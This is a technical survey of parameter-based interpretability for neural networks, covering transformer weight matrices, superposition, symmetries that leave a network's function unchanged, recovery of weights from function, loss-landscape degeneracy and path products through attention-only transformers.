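# Interpreting neural networks from their parameters: methods, symmetries and limits

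## What it means to read a network from its parameters

A neural network computes with two kinds of numbers. Its parameters, most of which are weights, are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output, so they differ from input to input. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what calculation a trained network performs. Most research in the field records a network's activations on text or images and looks for patterns in them. A smaller body of work analyzes the weights.

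Methods in that smaller body of work are called parameter-based. Some are also data-free, meaning they use only the weights, without inputs, forward passes (runs of the network on an input), or an auxiliary model trained on activations. Many parameter-based methods are not data-free, though the shared name tends to hide this.

### The matrices inside a transformer

The networks in question are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a form that suits the study of weights. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns each token into a vector, which becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual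 stream is a running vector with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer reads from the stream through one matrix and adds its result back through another. At the end, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the stream into logits.

Two types of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions, and it consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with four matrices. The query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, determine how much each position attends to each earlier one:

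$$A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)$$

Here $x$ holds the stream vectors, and the softmax turns scores into proportions that add up to one. The value matrix $W_V$ picks up information at the attended position, and the output matrix $W_O$ writes it into the stream at the attending position. Since these matrices act only in pairs, one can multiply each pair into a single matrix. The product $W_Q^T W_K$ is the head's QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and $W_O W_V$ is its OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a given position.

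An MLP layer works on each position separately. One matrix reads the stream into a set of neurons, typically four for each dimension of the stream. Each neuron then goes through a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A second matrix writes the result back to the stream. This description leaves out biases and layer normalization, a rescaling step that one can fold into the neighbouring matrices except for a scale factor that varies with the input.

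If we remove all the layers and keep only the embedding and unembedding, the whole model is the product $W_U W_E$. This product is a table with one entry for every pair of tokens, which gives the score of the second token when the first is the current one. At best, such a model approximates the log-probabilities of word pairs. In larger transformers the same product is one term among many, and Elhage and colleagues observe that it often helps with pairs that no general grammatical rule predicts, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". We can compute the entry for such a pair from the two matrices without running the model on any text.

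### Directions, features and superposition

Most matrices in a network have no tokens at either end, and to read them one has to break them into simpler parts. The simplest part is a rank-one matrix, the outer product $uv^T$ of two vectors. Applied to an input $x$, it gives

$$(uv^T)x = u\,(v \cdot x).$$

The rank-one matrix $uv^\top$ takes the dot product of an input $x$ with the read direction $v$ and multiplies the write direction $u$ by the result. With $v = (0,1)$ and $u = (2,1)$, the input $(3,5)$ produces $(10,5)$, while $(3,0)$ produces zero because it is perpendicular to $v$. A network may therefore contain many components that have no effect on a given input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this observation. Every matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, and parameter-based methods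 differ largely in which sum they choose.

Ideally each direction would correspond to a feature, a property of the input that the network represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the term hard to define and tentatively settled on a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They describe an activation vector as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present.

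However, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions, so some feature directions must then overlap, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were always present, the model kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a dot product that reads one feature also picks up about 0.31 of each neighbour. The model can tolerate this interference because rare features seldom occur together and the ReLU can filter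 out small errors.

Because of superposition, a neuron's weights often serve several unrelated features at once. The residual stream is also hard to interpret because its coordinates have no special status. Rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the output unchanged. Such a change is called a symmetry. MLP neurons do form a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. But features need not line up with neurons even there, so a reader still has to find the feature directions, often by using data.

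### How much data the methods use

Methods at one end of the range use only the weights, without running the network. One such method multiplies the matrices along a path through the network, as in the "Barack" example. Another is singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts ordered by size.

Other methods combine the weights with a dictionary of features learned from activations. One such dictionary is the transcoder, a wide layer trained to imitate an MLP layer's output from its input while only a few of its units are active at a time. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* fits a transcoder with 4,096 features to a one-layer transformer, then multiplies matrices to get the direct connection, or virtual weight, between each token, feature and output. The multiplication requires no text, but training the transcoder does.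 Features that never occur together in real text can still have a large interference weight between them, so the paper also uses about 537 million tokens of data to see which connections affect the output.

Parameter decomposition relies more heavily on data. It splits up a network's weights, but it uses a large amount of activation data to decide how to split them. Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix of a small language model into rank-one subcomponents, and they look for a split in which any one input needs only a few of them. They test which subcomponents are needed by running inputs with subcomponents weakened or removed in many combinations, and they train the decomposition so that the output stays close to the original. A second network uses the language model's activations to estimate which subcomponents can be removed on a given input. This second network is an eight-layer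 transformer with a width of 2,048, which implies roughly 400 million weights in its layers, while the whole language model has 67 million parameters.

Finally, some readers are trained on many sets of weights. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) review the wider field in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned many models in known ways and used them to train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes a compatible fine-tuned model describe how fine-tuning changed it. *Imprint Reader* (2026) similarly aims to describe in plain language weight updates that the reader did not see in training. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a constant stream of newly trained small transformers to predict a transformer's output on a given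 input from its weights. Training at first stalled at 45%, and the reader reached 99.0% accuracy on unseen transformers only after the researchers broke the calculation into steps. Such readers may never run the network they are reading, but they have learned from many other networks, and only further tests can show how well they work on a network unlike those.

### The case for starting from parameters

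Most researchers study activations because there are far fewer of them than parameters to look at. The one-layer transformer above has 2.9 million parameters, but its residual stream has only 256 dimensions. The main objection to studying activations is that they depend on the data as well as the network, so a pattern in them may come from the data alone.

Suppose a network takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and its calculation doesn't use any relation between them, but every example in the dataset happens to lie on one intricate curve. The activations will then trace that curve, or a distorted copy of it, even though nothing in the weights corresponds to it. An analyst may well mistake the curve for part of the network's calculation.

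The opposite error is to miss something that matters to the network because it does not stand out in the activations. For example, an MLP with ten hidden neurons that approximates $x^2$ outputs a single weighted sum of those neurons' activations, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional hidden space affects the result. The output weights give this direction immediately, but someone who looks only at the hidden activations, for instance by finding the directions in which they vary most, has no reason to pick it out. This is easy to correct for one small circuit, but much harder for a real layer, which may contain thousands of such circuits that overlap.

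A related problem with sparse autoencoders is that the features they learn may not be the ones the network uses. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Given red and blue squares and circles, it tends to learn four entries, one of them "blue square", because one active entry per object is sparser than two. Later layers may still read colour and shape separately. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, adds that larger sparse autoencoders yield ever finer features and do not converge on one true decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that a dictionary-based account has a different mathematical form from the network, which makes it hard to turn a finding into a precise edit of the weights or to predict what the network will do on other data.

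These examples are reasons for caution about activations, but they don't show that activation-based work fails. They are constructed, so they don't show how often such errors occur in practice. Researchers can also test a direction by deleting or amplifying it and seeing whether the output changes, although a direction that merely overlaps with the right one will also pass. In the $x^2$ example, the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden activations points along exactly the direction that matters. The argument supports using information about how the network computes, which is found in gradients as well as weights. For someone who only wants to know which concepts a network represents, "blue square" may be good enough.

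### Why weights need an anchor

Interpreting a network's weights requires knowing what its inputs and outputs represent. Someone could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe to use, because the same weights could be harmless for one choice of A and B and dangerous for another. Language models are an easier case because every column of $W_E$ and every row of $W_U$ belongs to a known token, which is why we can interpret the "Barack" entry. A direction in the middle of the network has no such label until somebody connects it to tokens or to inputs.

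In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose language model, the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters as text, without tools or class names. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with four classes of vehicle and six of animal. Claude named the dataset and found a real pattern in the output weights that separates the vehicles from the animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different output positions. Claude still found the group of four, but it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted because it had assigned names in the dataset's usual order. It also described a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photos.

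Most of these results come from single runs of one model. They also do not prove that names are impossible to recover. The prompts identified the inputs as red, green and blue channels, so a reader that traced the whole calculation might have worked out which output responds to aeroplanes. Claude appears to have supplied the names from memory instead. Ahmed was following up a report by Takehi and colleagues, in which another model, GPT-6 Astra, named the game that a small network had learned to play. The prompt in that report stated what each input channel represented, such as obstacles or reward targets, which linked the input weights to known parts of the game. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication of that report with Claude, includes untrained networks among its controls, for which an answer drawn from prior familiarity would be wrong.

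### Weights as source code

Programmers distinguish between static analysis, which examines source code without executing it, and observation of a program as it runs. Goodfire applies this distinction to neural networks, comparing parameters to source code and activations to runtime variables. A network has one fixed set of weights but unlimited possible inputs, each with its own activations. A data-free method needs only some matrix arithmetic, with no large dataset to process or activations to store, and its results do not depend on which inputs a tester thought to try. Such a method could conceivably provide a low-compute first check for harmful behaviour before anyone runs the model.

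A static reading of the weights cannot show how a network behaves on a specific input. The weights define the operations the network can perform, and the input determines which take effect, through the attention pattern and the neurons it activates. For example, one can calculate from an OV circuit what a head would write if it attended to a given token, but whether it attends to that token in a particular sentence depends on the rest of the sentence. Weights may support estimates of a network's average behaviour, but they are a poor guide to rare and extreme behaviour, which often matters most for safety.

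The comparison also fits some parameter-based methods much better than others. Goodfire says its own parameter decomposition takes a nontrivial amount of computation, and a decomposition learned from one collection of text may miss parts of the network that are used only on other text.

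## Changes to the parameters that leave the function unchanged

Some changes to a neural network's parameters leave its function unchanged, just as a programmer can rename a variable throughout a program without affecting the results. Some go well beyond renaming. For example, one can mix the numbers inside an attention head in almost any proportion, as long as another matrix in the head undoes the mixing. These changes are called symmetries, and some papers call them gauge transformations or reparameterizations. If a method of reading weights gives different results for two networks related by a symmetry, those results depend partly on how each network happens to store its function.

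### Hidden neurons

An MLP layer with nonlinearity $\sigma$ computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$. Row $i$ of $W_1$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, and column $i$ of $W_2$ holds its output weights. If we swap two rows of $W_1$ and the matching columns of $W_2$, the layer adds the same contributions in a different order, so its output stays the same. This holds for every $\sigma$.

ReLU neurons have a second symmetry. For any positive $c$, $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$, so we can multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by $c$ and divide its output weights by $c$. A tanh neuron doesn't allow this, but we can flip the signs of its input and output weights together. The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, doesn't allow rescaling either, as *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes. Many recent language models use a gated MLP, which computes

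$$W_2\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The $W_{\text{up}}$ branch is linear, so we can rescale its rows and compensate in $W_2$, but we have to leave $W_{\text{gate}}$ alone.

Because of rescaling, the size of a ReLU neuron's input weights has no meaning by itself, but the outer product of its output and input weights does, because the factor $c$ cancels. Rescaling also changes gradients, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that, for components with this kind of reciprocal scaling, the scales can be chosen to give any ranking of the components by raw gradient size without changing the function.

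### Attention heads

A head's attention scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q^TW_K$. Let $M$ be any invertible matrix of the head's width, and replace $W_Q$ with $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $M^{-T}W_K$, where $M^{-T}$ is the inverse of the transpose. Then

$$(MW_Q)^T(M^{-T}W_K) = W_Q^TM^TM^{-T}W_K = W_Q^TW_K.$$

The value and output matrices have a similar freedom. For any invertible $N$, replacing $W_V$ with $NW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_ON^{-1}$ gives $W_ON^{-1}NW_V = W_OW_V$. This leaves the function unchanged because the only step between the two matrices is a weighted average of the value vectors, which is linear. In models where several query heads share one set of values, those heads must also share one $N$, as *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) describes. Low-rank adapters have the same freedom because they are also products of two matrices. We can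 also reorder the heads in a layer, since the layer adds up their outputs.

A small example shows how much $M$ can alter. Take a head of width two with

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular value decomposition of $W_Q$ splits it into two rank-one parts with sizes (singular values) 3 and 1. The larger part reads the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$, so it weighs both stream coordinates equally. Now let $M = \text{diag}(10, 0.1)$. The matrices become

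$$MW_Q = \begin{pmatrix}20&10\\0.1&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^{-T}W_K = \begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of the new query matrix are about 22.4 and 0.13, and its larger part reads $(0.89, 0.45)$, which gives the first coordinate twice the weight of the second. But the product is the same as before:

$$\begin{pmatrix}20&0.1\\10&0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

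Someone who decomposed the query matrix alone would describe these two heads quite differently, although they attend identically on every input.

Many current models restrict $M$ by using rotary position embeddings, or RoPE. RoPE groups a head's coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score between two tokens at distance $\tau$ then depends on $W_Q^TR(\tau)W_K$, where $R(\tau)$ contains the rotations. To leave the scores unchanged, $M$ has to satisfy

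$$M^TR(\tau)M^{-T} = R(\tau)\quad\text{for every distance }\tau,$$

which means that $M^T$ must commute with all the rotations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which matrices do. If the rates all differ, $M$ can only rotate each pair and multiply it by a positive factor. This leaves two free numbers per pair, so a head of width 128 has 128 free numbers in $M$ instead of 16,384. The matrix $\text{diag}(10, 0.1)$ from the example no longer qualifies, because it would turn the quarter-turn rotation

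$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{into}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&-100\\0.01&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Reflections fail too, even though they preserve lengths, as *FPTQuant* (2025) points out. RoPE places no restriction on $N$.

Even with RoPE, the geometry inside a head isn't fixed, because each pair can have its own scale factor. Yao and colleagues give KeyDiff as a practical example. To save memory, KeyDiff discards stored keys according to the cosine similarity between them, so two models that compute the same function could discard different tokens. They dispute that cosines between keys can explain what the head computes, but not that KeyDiff works well in practice.

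The softmax adds one more symmetry. Adding the same constant to all its inputs doesn't change its output, because every exponential is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax normalizes. In a head without RoPE, a bias on the keys adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, so it has no effect. At the end of the model, adding one vector to every row of $W_U$ shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

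### The residual stream

The residual stream passes through every layer, so changing its basis requires changing weights throughout the network. Suppose we replace each stream vector $x$ with $Px$, where $P$ is invertible. We multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $P$ on the left, including the embedding $W_E$, and every matrix that reads from it by $P^{-1}$ on the right, including the unembedding $W_U$. A reading matrix $W$ then gives $WP^{-1}Px = Wx$, as before. In a transformer without normalization, this leaves the function unchanged for any invertible $P$.

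Most transformers do normalize the stream before each layer reads it. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The division depends on the vector's length, which a general $P$ changes by a factor that varies with $x$. An orthogonal matrix $Q$, meaning a rotation or reflection, preserves every length, so normalizing $Qx$ gives the same result as normalizing $x$ and then applying $Q$. This generally fails once the gains scale the coordinates by different amounts, but we can fold the gains into the columns of the next matrix. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that an RMSNorm transformer in this form allows any orthogonal change of the stream. It also shows how to convert LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the mean, to RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into the matrices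 that write to the stream.

Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to compress models. They rotated the signals so that the directions of greatest variation came first, then deleted the last coordinates. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks for which it had seen no examples.

RMSNorm also allows one change of scale. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by the same positive number, the normalization divides that number out almost exactly. The small error arises because implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

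### Which quantities stay the same

Products that start and end at tokens are the safest to interpret, because the tokens fix both ends. The direct path gives $W_UP^{-1}PW_E = W_UW_E$, and the changes cancel in the same way in $W_UW_OW_VW_E$, the table of what a head writes for each token it attends to. The two changes of scale above still require some care. Because of the softmax, we should compare a token's logit with other logits rather than interpret it alone. The common factor $c$ on the writing matrices multiplies $W_UW_E$ by $c$ but $W_UW_OW_VW_E$ by $c^2$, so comparing the strengths of those two paths requires the actual normalization factors, which depend on the input.

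A change of basis $P$ in the residual stream transforms the two circuits of an attention head differently. The OV product maps one stream vector to another, so it becomes $P(W_OW_V)P^{-1}$. Its eigenvalues stay the same, and each eigenvector $v$ becomes $Pv$. The QK product is a bilinear form, which takes two stream vectors and returns a number, so it becomes $P^{-T}(W_Q^TW_K)P^{-1}$. The two rules agree when $P$ is orthogonal, because $P^{-T}$ then equals $P$. Otherwise, the eigenvalues of the QK product can change.

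We can see the difference by using one matrix in both roles. The matrix $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1, which are also its singular values. Let $P = \text{diag}(2, 1)$. As an OV product, the matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\0.5&2\end{pmatrix},$$

which still has eigenvalues 3 and 1, though its singular values are now about 3.39 and 0.89. As a QK product it becomes

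$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of about 2.15 and 0.35.

A direction that a component writes changes from $v$ to $Pv$, while a direction it reads changes from $w$ to $P^{-T}w$. The dot product $w\cdot v$ stays the same, so the strength of a connection from a writer to a reader does not depend on $P$. However, the cosine between two write directions depends on $P$ unless $P$ is orthogonal. Yao and colleagues observe that researchers often treat read and write directions as interchangeable because a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

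The table below leaves out the common factor and the constant added to all logits. Its second column covers changes of $M$ and $N$ in a head and the reordering and rescaling of neurons in an MLP layer.

| Quantity | Changes inside a layer | Any invertible $P$ | Orthogonal $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-to-token products, such as $W_UW_OW_VW_E$ | same | same | same |
| Singular values of $W_Q$ alone | change | change | same |
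| Eigenvalues of the OV product | same | same | same |
| Singular values of the OV product | same | change | same |
| Tokens that a singular vector of the OV product favours | same | change | same |
| Eigenvalues of the QK product | same | change | same |
| Singular values of the QK product | same | change | same |
| Virtual weight between two ReLU neurons | changes by a positive factor | same | same |
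| Cosine between two neurons' write directions | same | change | same |
| Individual coordinates of the stream | same | change | change |

Since current transformers normalize the stream, the last column usually applies, but only after we have folded in the gains. Before that, doubling a gain and halving the matching columns of the matrices that read it leaves the function the same but changes the singular values of those matrices and of their products. Two people who analyze the same model can therefore get different singular values if only one of them folds in the gains.

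### Privileged bases

The architecture singles out MLP neurons as coordinates, and RoPE singles out pairs of coordinates inside a head. A head without RoPE has no privileged basis, and neither does the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer, at least as far as the function is concerned. Some researchers create a privileged basis by training for sparsity, which makes some choices of coordinates better than others.

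In trained transformers, some stream coordinates nevertheless behave differently from the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these dimensions sometimes took absolute values above 6, far larger than the values in the other dimensions. If features pointed in random directions, each would spread over all the coordinates, and the entries of a stream vector would look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

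They then tested possible causes. LayerNorm depends slightly on the coordinates, so they trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that does not, and the outliers remained. To test whether rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic were responsible, they rotated the finished model's weights, and the loss barely moved from its baseline of about 3.02. Finally, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the stream had a kurtosis of 3, and the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed. The tails nearly vanished when each read and write had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the original, so the special coordinates appear to be a side effect of training.

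The main remaining candidate explanation was Adam, the optimizer Elhage and colleagues used, though they did not claim to have proved it. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, so its steps depend on the coordinates. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, compares Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). If we rotate a network's parameters, train it and rotate them back, SGD yields the same model as it would without the rotation, while Adam yields a different one. Caples explains in a comment that a model trained with SGD has no privileged basis because SGD treats all directions alike and random initialization is extremely unlikely to pick one out. This supports the explanation, but how Adam aligns features with coordinates is still unclear.

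SGD is neutral about rotations but not about every symmetry. Consider a product $BA$, rewritten as $(cB)(A/c)$. *Same Function, Different Gradients* calculates that one small step of gradient descent changes the product by

$$-\eta\,(c^2U + c^{-2}V),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $U$ and $V$ are the changes that come from updating $A$ and $B$ in the original version. With $c = 10$, the first term counts 100 times as much as before and the second a hundredth as much. Two networks that compute the same function can thus become different after a single step.

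Weights can therefore hold traces of training that the function doesn't contain. Training produces one particular set of weights, and Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of those weights is a fact about that network. One could object to the whole discussion of symmetries for this reason, but they argue that a finding about this geometry concerns the weights together with the procedure that produced them. To make a more general claim, a researcher would have to show that the finding holds across random seeds and training runs.

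### Recovering parameters from a function

Mathematicians have also asked whether the known symmetries are the only ones. If they are, someone who knows a network's output on every possible input can in principle work out its weights, apart from those symmetries. Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, announced that, aside from technicalities, this can be done for tanh networks with any number of layers. The output determines the number and size of the layers as well as the weights, up to the order of the neurons and the sign flips described earlier. Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, set out the mathematics at length.

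The results for ReLU networks are weaker. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) show that every architecture in which no layer is wider than the one before has at least one network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and positive rescaling. No other symmetry therefore applies to every network of that shape, but individual networks may still have more. For example, a neuron in the second hidden layer with negative input weights and a negative bias never activates, because the ReLU outputs it receives are never negative, so its output weights can be changed without affecting the function. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that randomly chosen weights have a nonzero chance of allowing extra symmetries. It also finds that when there are none, one can often recover the weights in practice.

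Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, estimated how common these extra symmetries are in randomly initialized networks. Their experiments suggest that the probability that a network has none falls towards 0 as networks get deeper and rises towards 1 as they get wider. Checking one layer at a time may not reveal the extra symmetries. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs networks in which the function of each pair of neighbouring layers determines that pair's weights up to the usual symmetries, but the function of the whole network does not determine the network's weights up to those symmetries.

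For transformers, the strongest theorems cover a single attention layer. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) assume that each head's four matrices have full rank and that the heads attend in different ways. Both conditions hold for almost all weights. If two such layers give the same output for every input sequence, reordering the heads and changing $M$ and $N$ turns one into the other. The paper also proves the corresponding result for RoPE, where fewer choices of $M$ are allowed.

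Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, reach the same groups and count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters, which matches 144 heads with two free 64-by-64 matrices each. They also applied the changes to GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. But their group for a whole model combines separate changes to each layer, so it leaves out rotations of the residual stream. With 768 stream dimensions, those rotations would add almost 300,000 redundant dimensions. Tran and colleagues say they know of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model, and this seems the safer description of the current mathematics.

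Redundant dimensions make up about 1% of such a model, but they have a large effect on comparisons between networks. Tran and colleagues retrained the first attention layer of small transformers from different starting points and then averaged the models' weights. Averaging usually raises the loss, because corresponding parts of the two models sit in different places. Matching up the heads alone left between 41% and 96% of this increase. When the researchers also aligned the coordinates inside each head, about 7% to 12% remained. Much of the apparent difference between these attention layers therefore came from symmetries. But the researchers could not remove the increase when they retrained entire models on large datasets such as ImageNet. Those models may differ in what they compute, or the matching may have missed some symmetries.

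### Directions that are flat only on the data

The changes described so far leave the output the same on every possible input. Other changes leave it the same on the training data but alter it on other inputs. If the second input to a network is zero in every training example, the weights applied to it can take any value without affecting the training loss. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes the general case, in which the first layer's weights change along directions that never occur in the data. Similarly, if two hidden neurons always have equal activations on the data, a later neuron can put more weight on one and correspondingly less on the other, and its output will change only on inputs that make the two differ.

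Moving the parameters along a flat direction does not change the training loss. A method that treats such directions as redundant would get the network's behaviour right on familiar inputs but could get it wrong on unusual ones. A method that uses only the weights has the opposite problem, because it cannot tell which differences in the weights would affect the network's behaviour on the training data.

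Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, can measure how flat the loss is around a trained network. The measure is based on the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Apart from logarithmic factors, this volume shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is called the local learning coefficient. With two parameters and the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, these settings form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$, the second parameter has no effect and $\lambda = \tfrac12$. If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^4$, the second parameter has only a slight effect near the minimum and $\lambda = \tfrac34$. A lower coefficient means more flatness, or degeneracy. Both exact symmetries and directions that are flat only on the data lower the coefficient, so it can't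 be used alone to distinguish between them.

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq et al., 2024) argues that degeneracy obscures the features that a network computes with. Researchers can work around known cases, for instance by multiplying $W_O$ and $W_V$ together. But singular learning theory suggests that networks that generalize well have further degeneracy that depends on what they have learned, so it can't be derived from the architecture. The theory's predictions apply directly only at the lowest possible loss, which real networks don't reach, so the paper proposes changes to the theory before using it. It also develops a way to search for modules in a network by looking for the degeneracy they would create.

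Flatness can also vary between inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), an early paper on parameter decomposition, contrasts the learning coefficient, which covers the whole data distribution, with directions in parameter space that one can remove on some inputs but not others. Its method searches for such directions without requiring the inputs to be grouped in advance.

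## Multiplying weight matrices along a path, and proofs built on the products

Products of weight matrices that start and end at tokens are a natural place to start interpreting a transformer, because the tokens give both ends a known meaning. But researchers first multiplied weights across layers in image classifiers, where the ends of a product have no such meaning.

### Expanded weights in an image classifier

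*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes how to read the weights of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies images. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every place in the image, so the weights between two layers form an array with four indices: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input neuron and output neuron. If we fix the two neurons, we get a small grid that we can plot to see at which offsets the input neuron excites or inhibits the output neuron. The plot means little until we know what the two neurons respond to.

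To supply this context, Voss and colleagues use feature visualization, which generates an image that a neuron responds to strongly. They liken these images to the variable names a programmer makes up while reverse-engineering a compiled program. With these labels, they can see that the weights of one car-detecting neuron favour windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part. The method doesn't need a dataset, but it isn't strictly data-free because generating the images means running the network.

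The neurons of interest are often not in adjacent layers, so Voss and colleagues multiply the weights of the layers between them and either ignore the nonlinear steps or replace each with the closest linear one. They call the results expanded weights. For example, one neuron gets its strongest inputs from five neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding the weights one layer further back shows that these five together detect an absence of colour in the centre. Expanded weights also let a reader skip bottleneck layers, which compress many channels into a few and whose neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

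Ignoring the nonlinear steps can give the wrong answer. Let $x$ measure how much more fine detail there is on the left of a patch than on the right. A network can detect a boundary in either direction by adding two neurons:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) = |x|.$$

Without the ReLUs, the sum is $x - x = 0$, so the expanded weight is zero even though the detector depends entirely on $x$. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in InceptionV1. In some contexts, neurons for high-frequency patterns excite a boundary detector two layers later, and in others they inhibit it, but the expanded weights show no influence. The gradient would reveal the influence, but computing it requires an image.

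There are also too many weights to look at. Voss and colleagues usually examined the largest and did not know how much the many small ones mattered. Sometimes they could summarize the weights of a group of neurons with a few factors. For example, two factors, one for high frequencies and one for low, account for much of what six related detectors respond to.

### Paths through an attention-only transformer

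Transformers suit this technique better because the residual stream is linear, and so is an attention head once its attention pattern is fixed. In a transformer without MLP layers, products along paths are exact. Elhage and colleagues trained small models of this kind, typically with 12 heads of width 64 in each layer.

A one-layer model embeds the tokens, adds the output of each head to the stream and applies the unembedding. Multiplying this out turns the model into a sum with one term for every path. If $t_i$ is the vector that marks which token stands at position $i$, the logits at that position are

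$$W_UW_E\,t_i + \sum_h\sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_UW_O^hW_V^hW_E\big)\,t_j.$$

The first term is the direct path from the current token to the output. Each of the others goes through one head $h$, which carries information from an earlier position $j$ in proportion to the attention $A^h_{ij}$. The attention is a softmax over the scores

$$t_i^T\big(W_E^TW_Q^{hT}W_K^hW_E\big)\,t_j.$$

Each of the two bracketed products is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. These tables are the head's QK and OV circuits extended to tokens at both ends, or its QK table and OV table for short.

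To read a head, we can pick an earlier token, find the current tokens that attend to it most strongly in the QK table, and then find the next tokens whose logits it raises most in the OV table. Elhage and colleagues call these three tokens a skip-trigram. In one of their examples, "Israel" earlier in the text makes "nes" more likely after "K", as in "Knesset". Another arises because tokenizers usually encode "Ralph" as a single token after a space, but otherwise split it into "R" and "alph". Some heads therefore attend from "R" to the earlier complete name and predict "alph".

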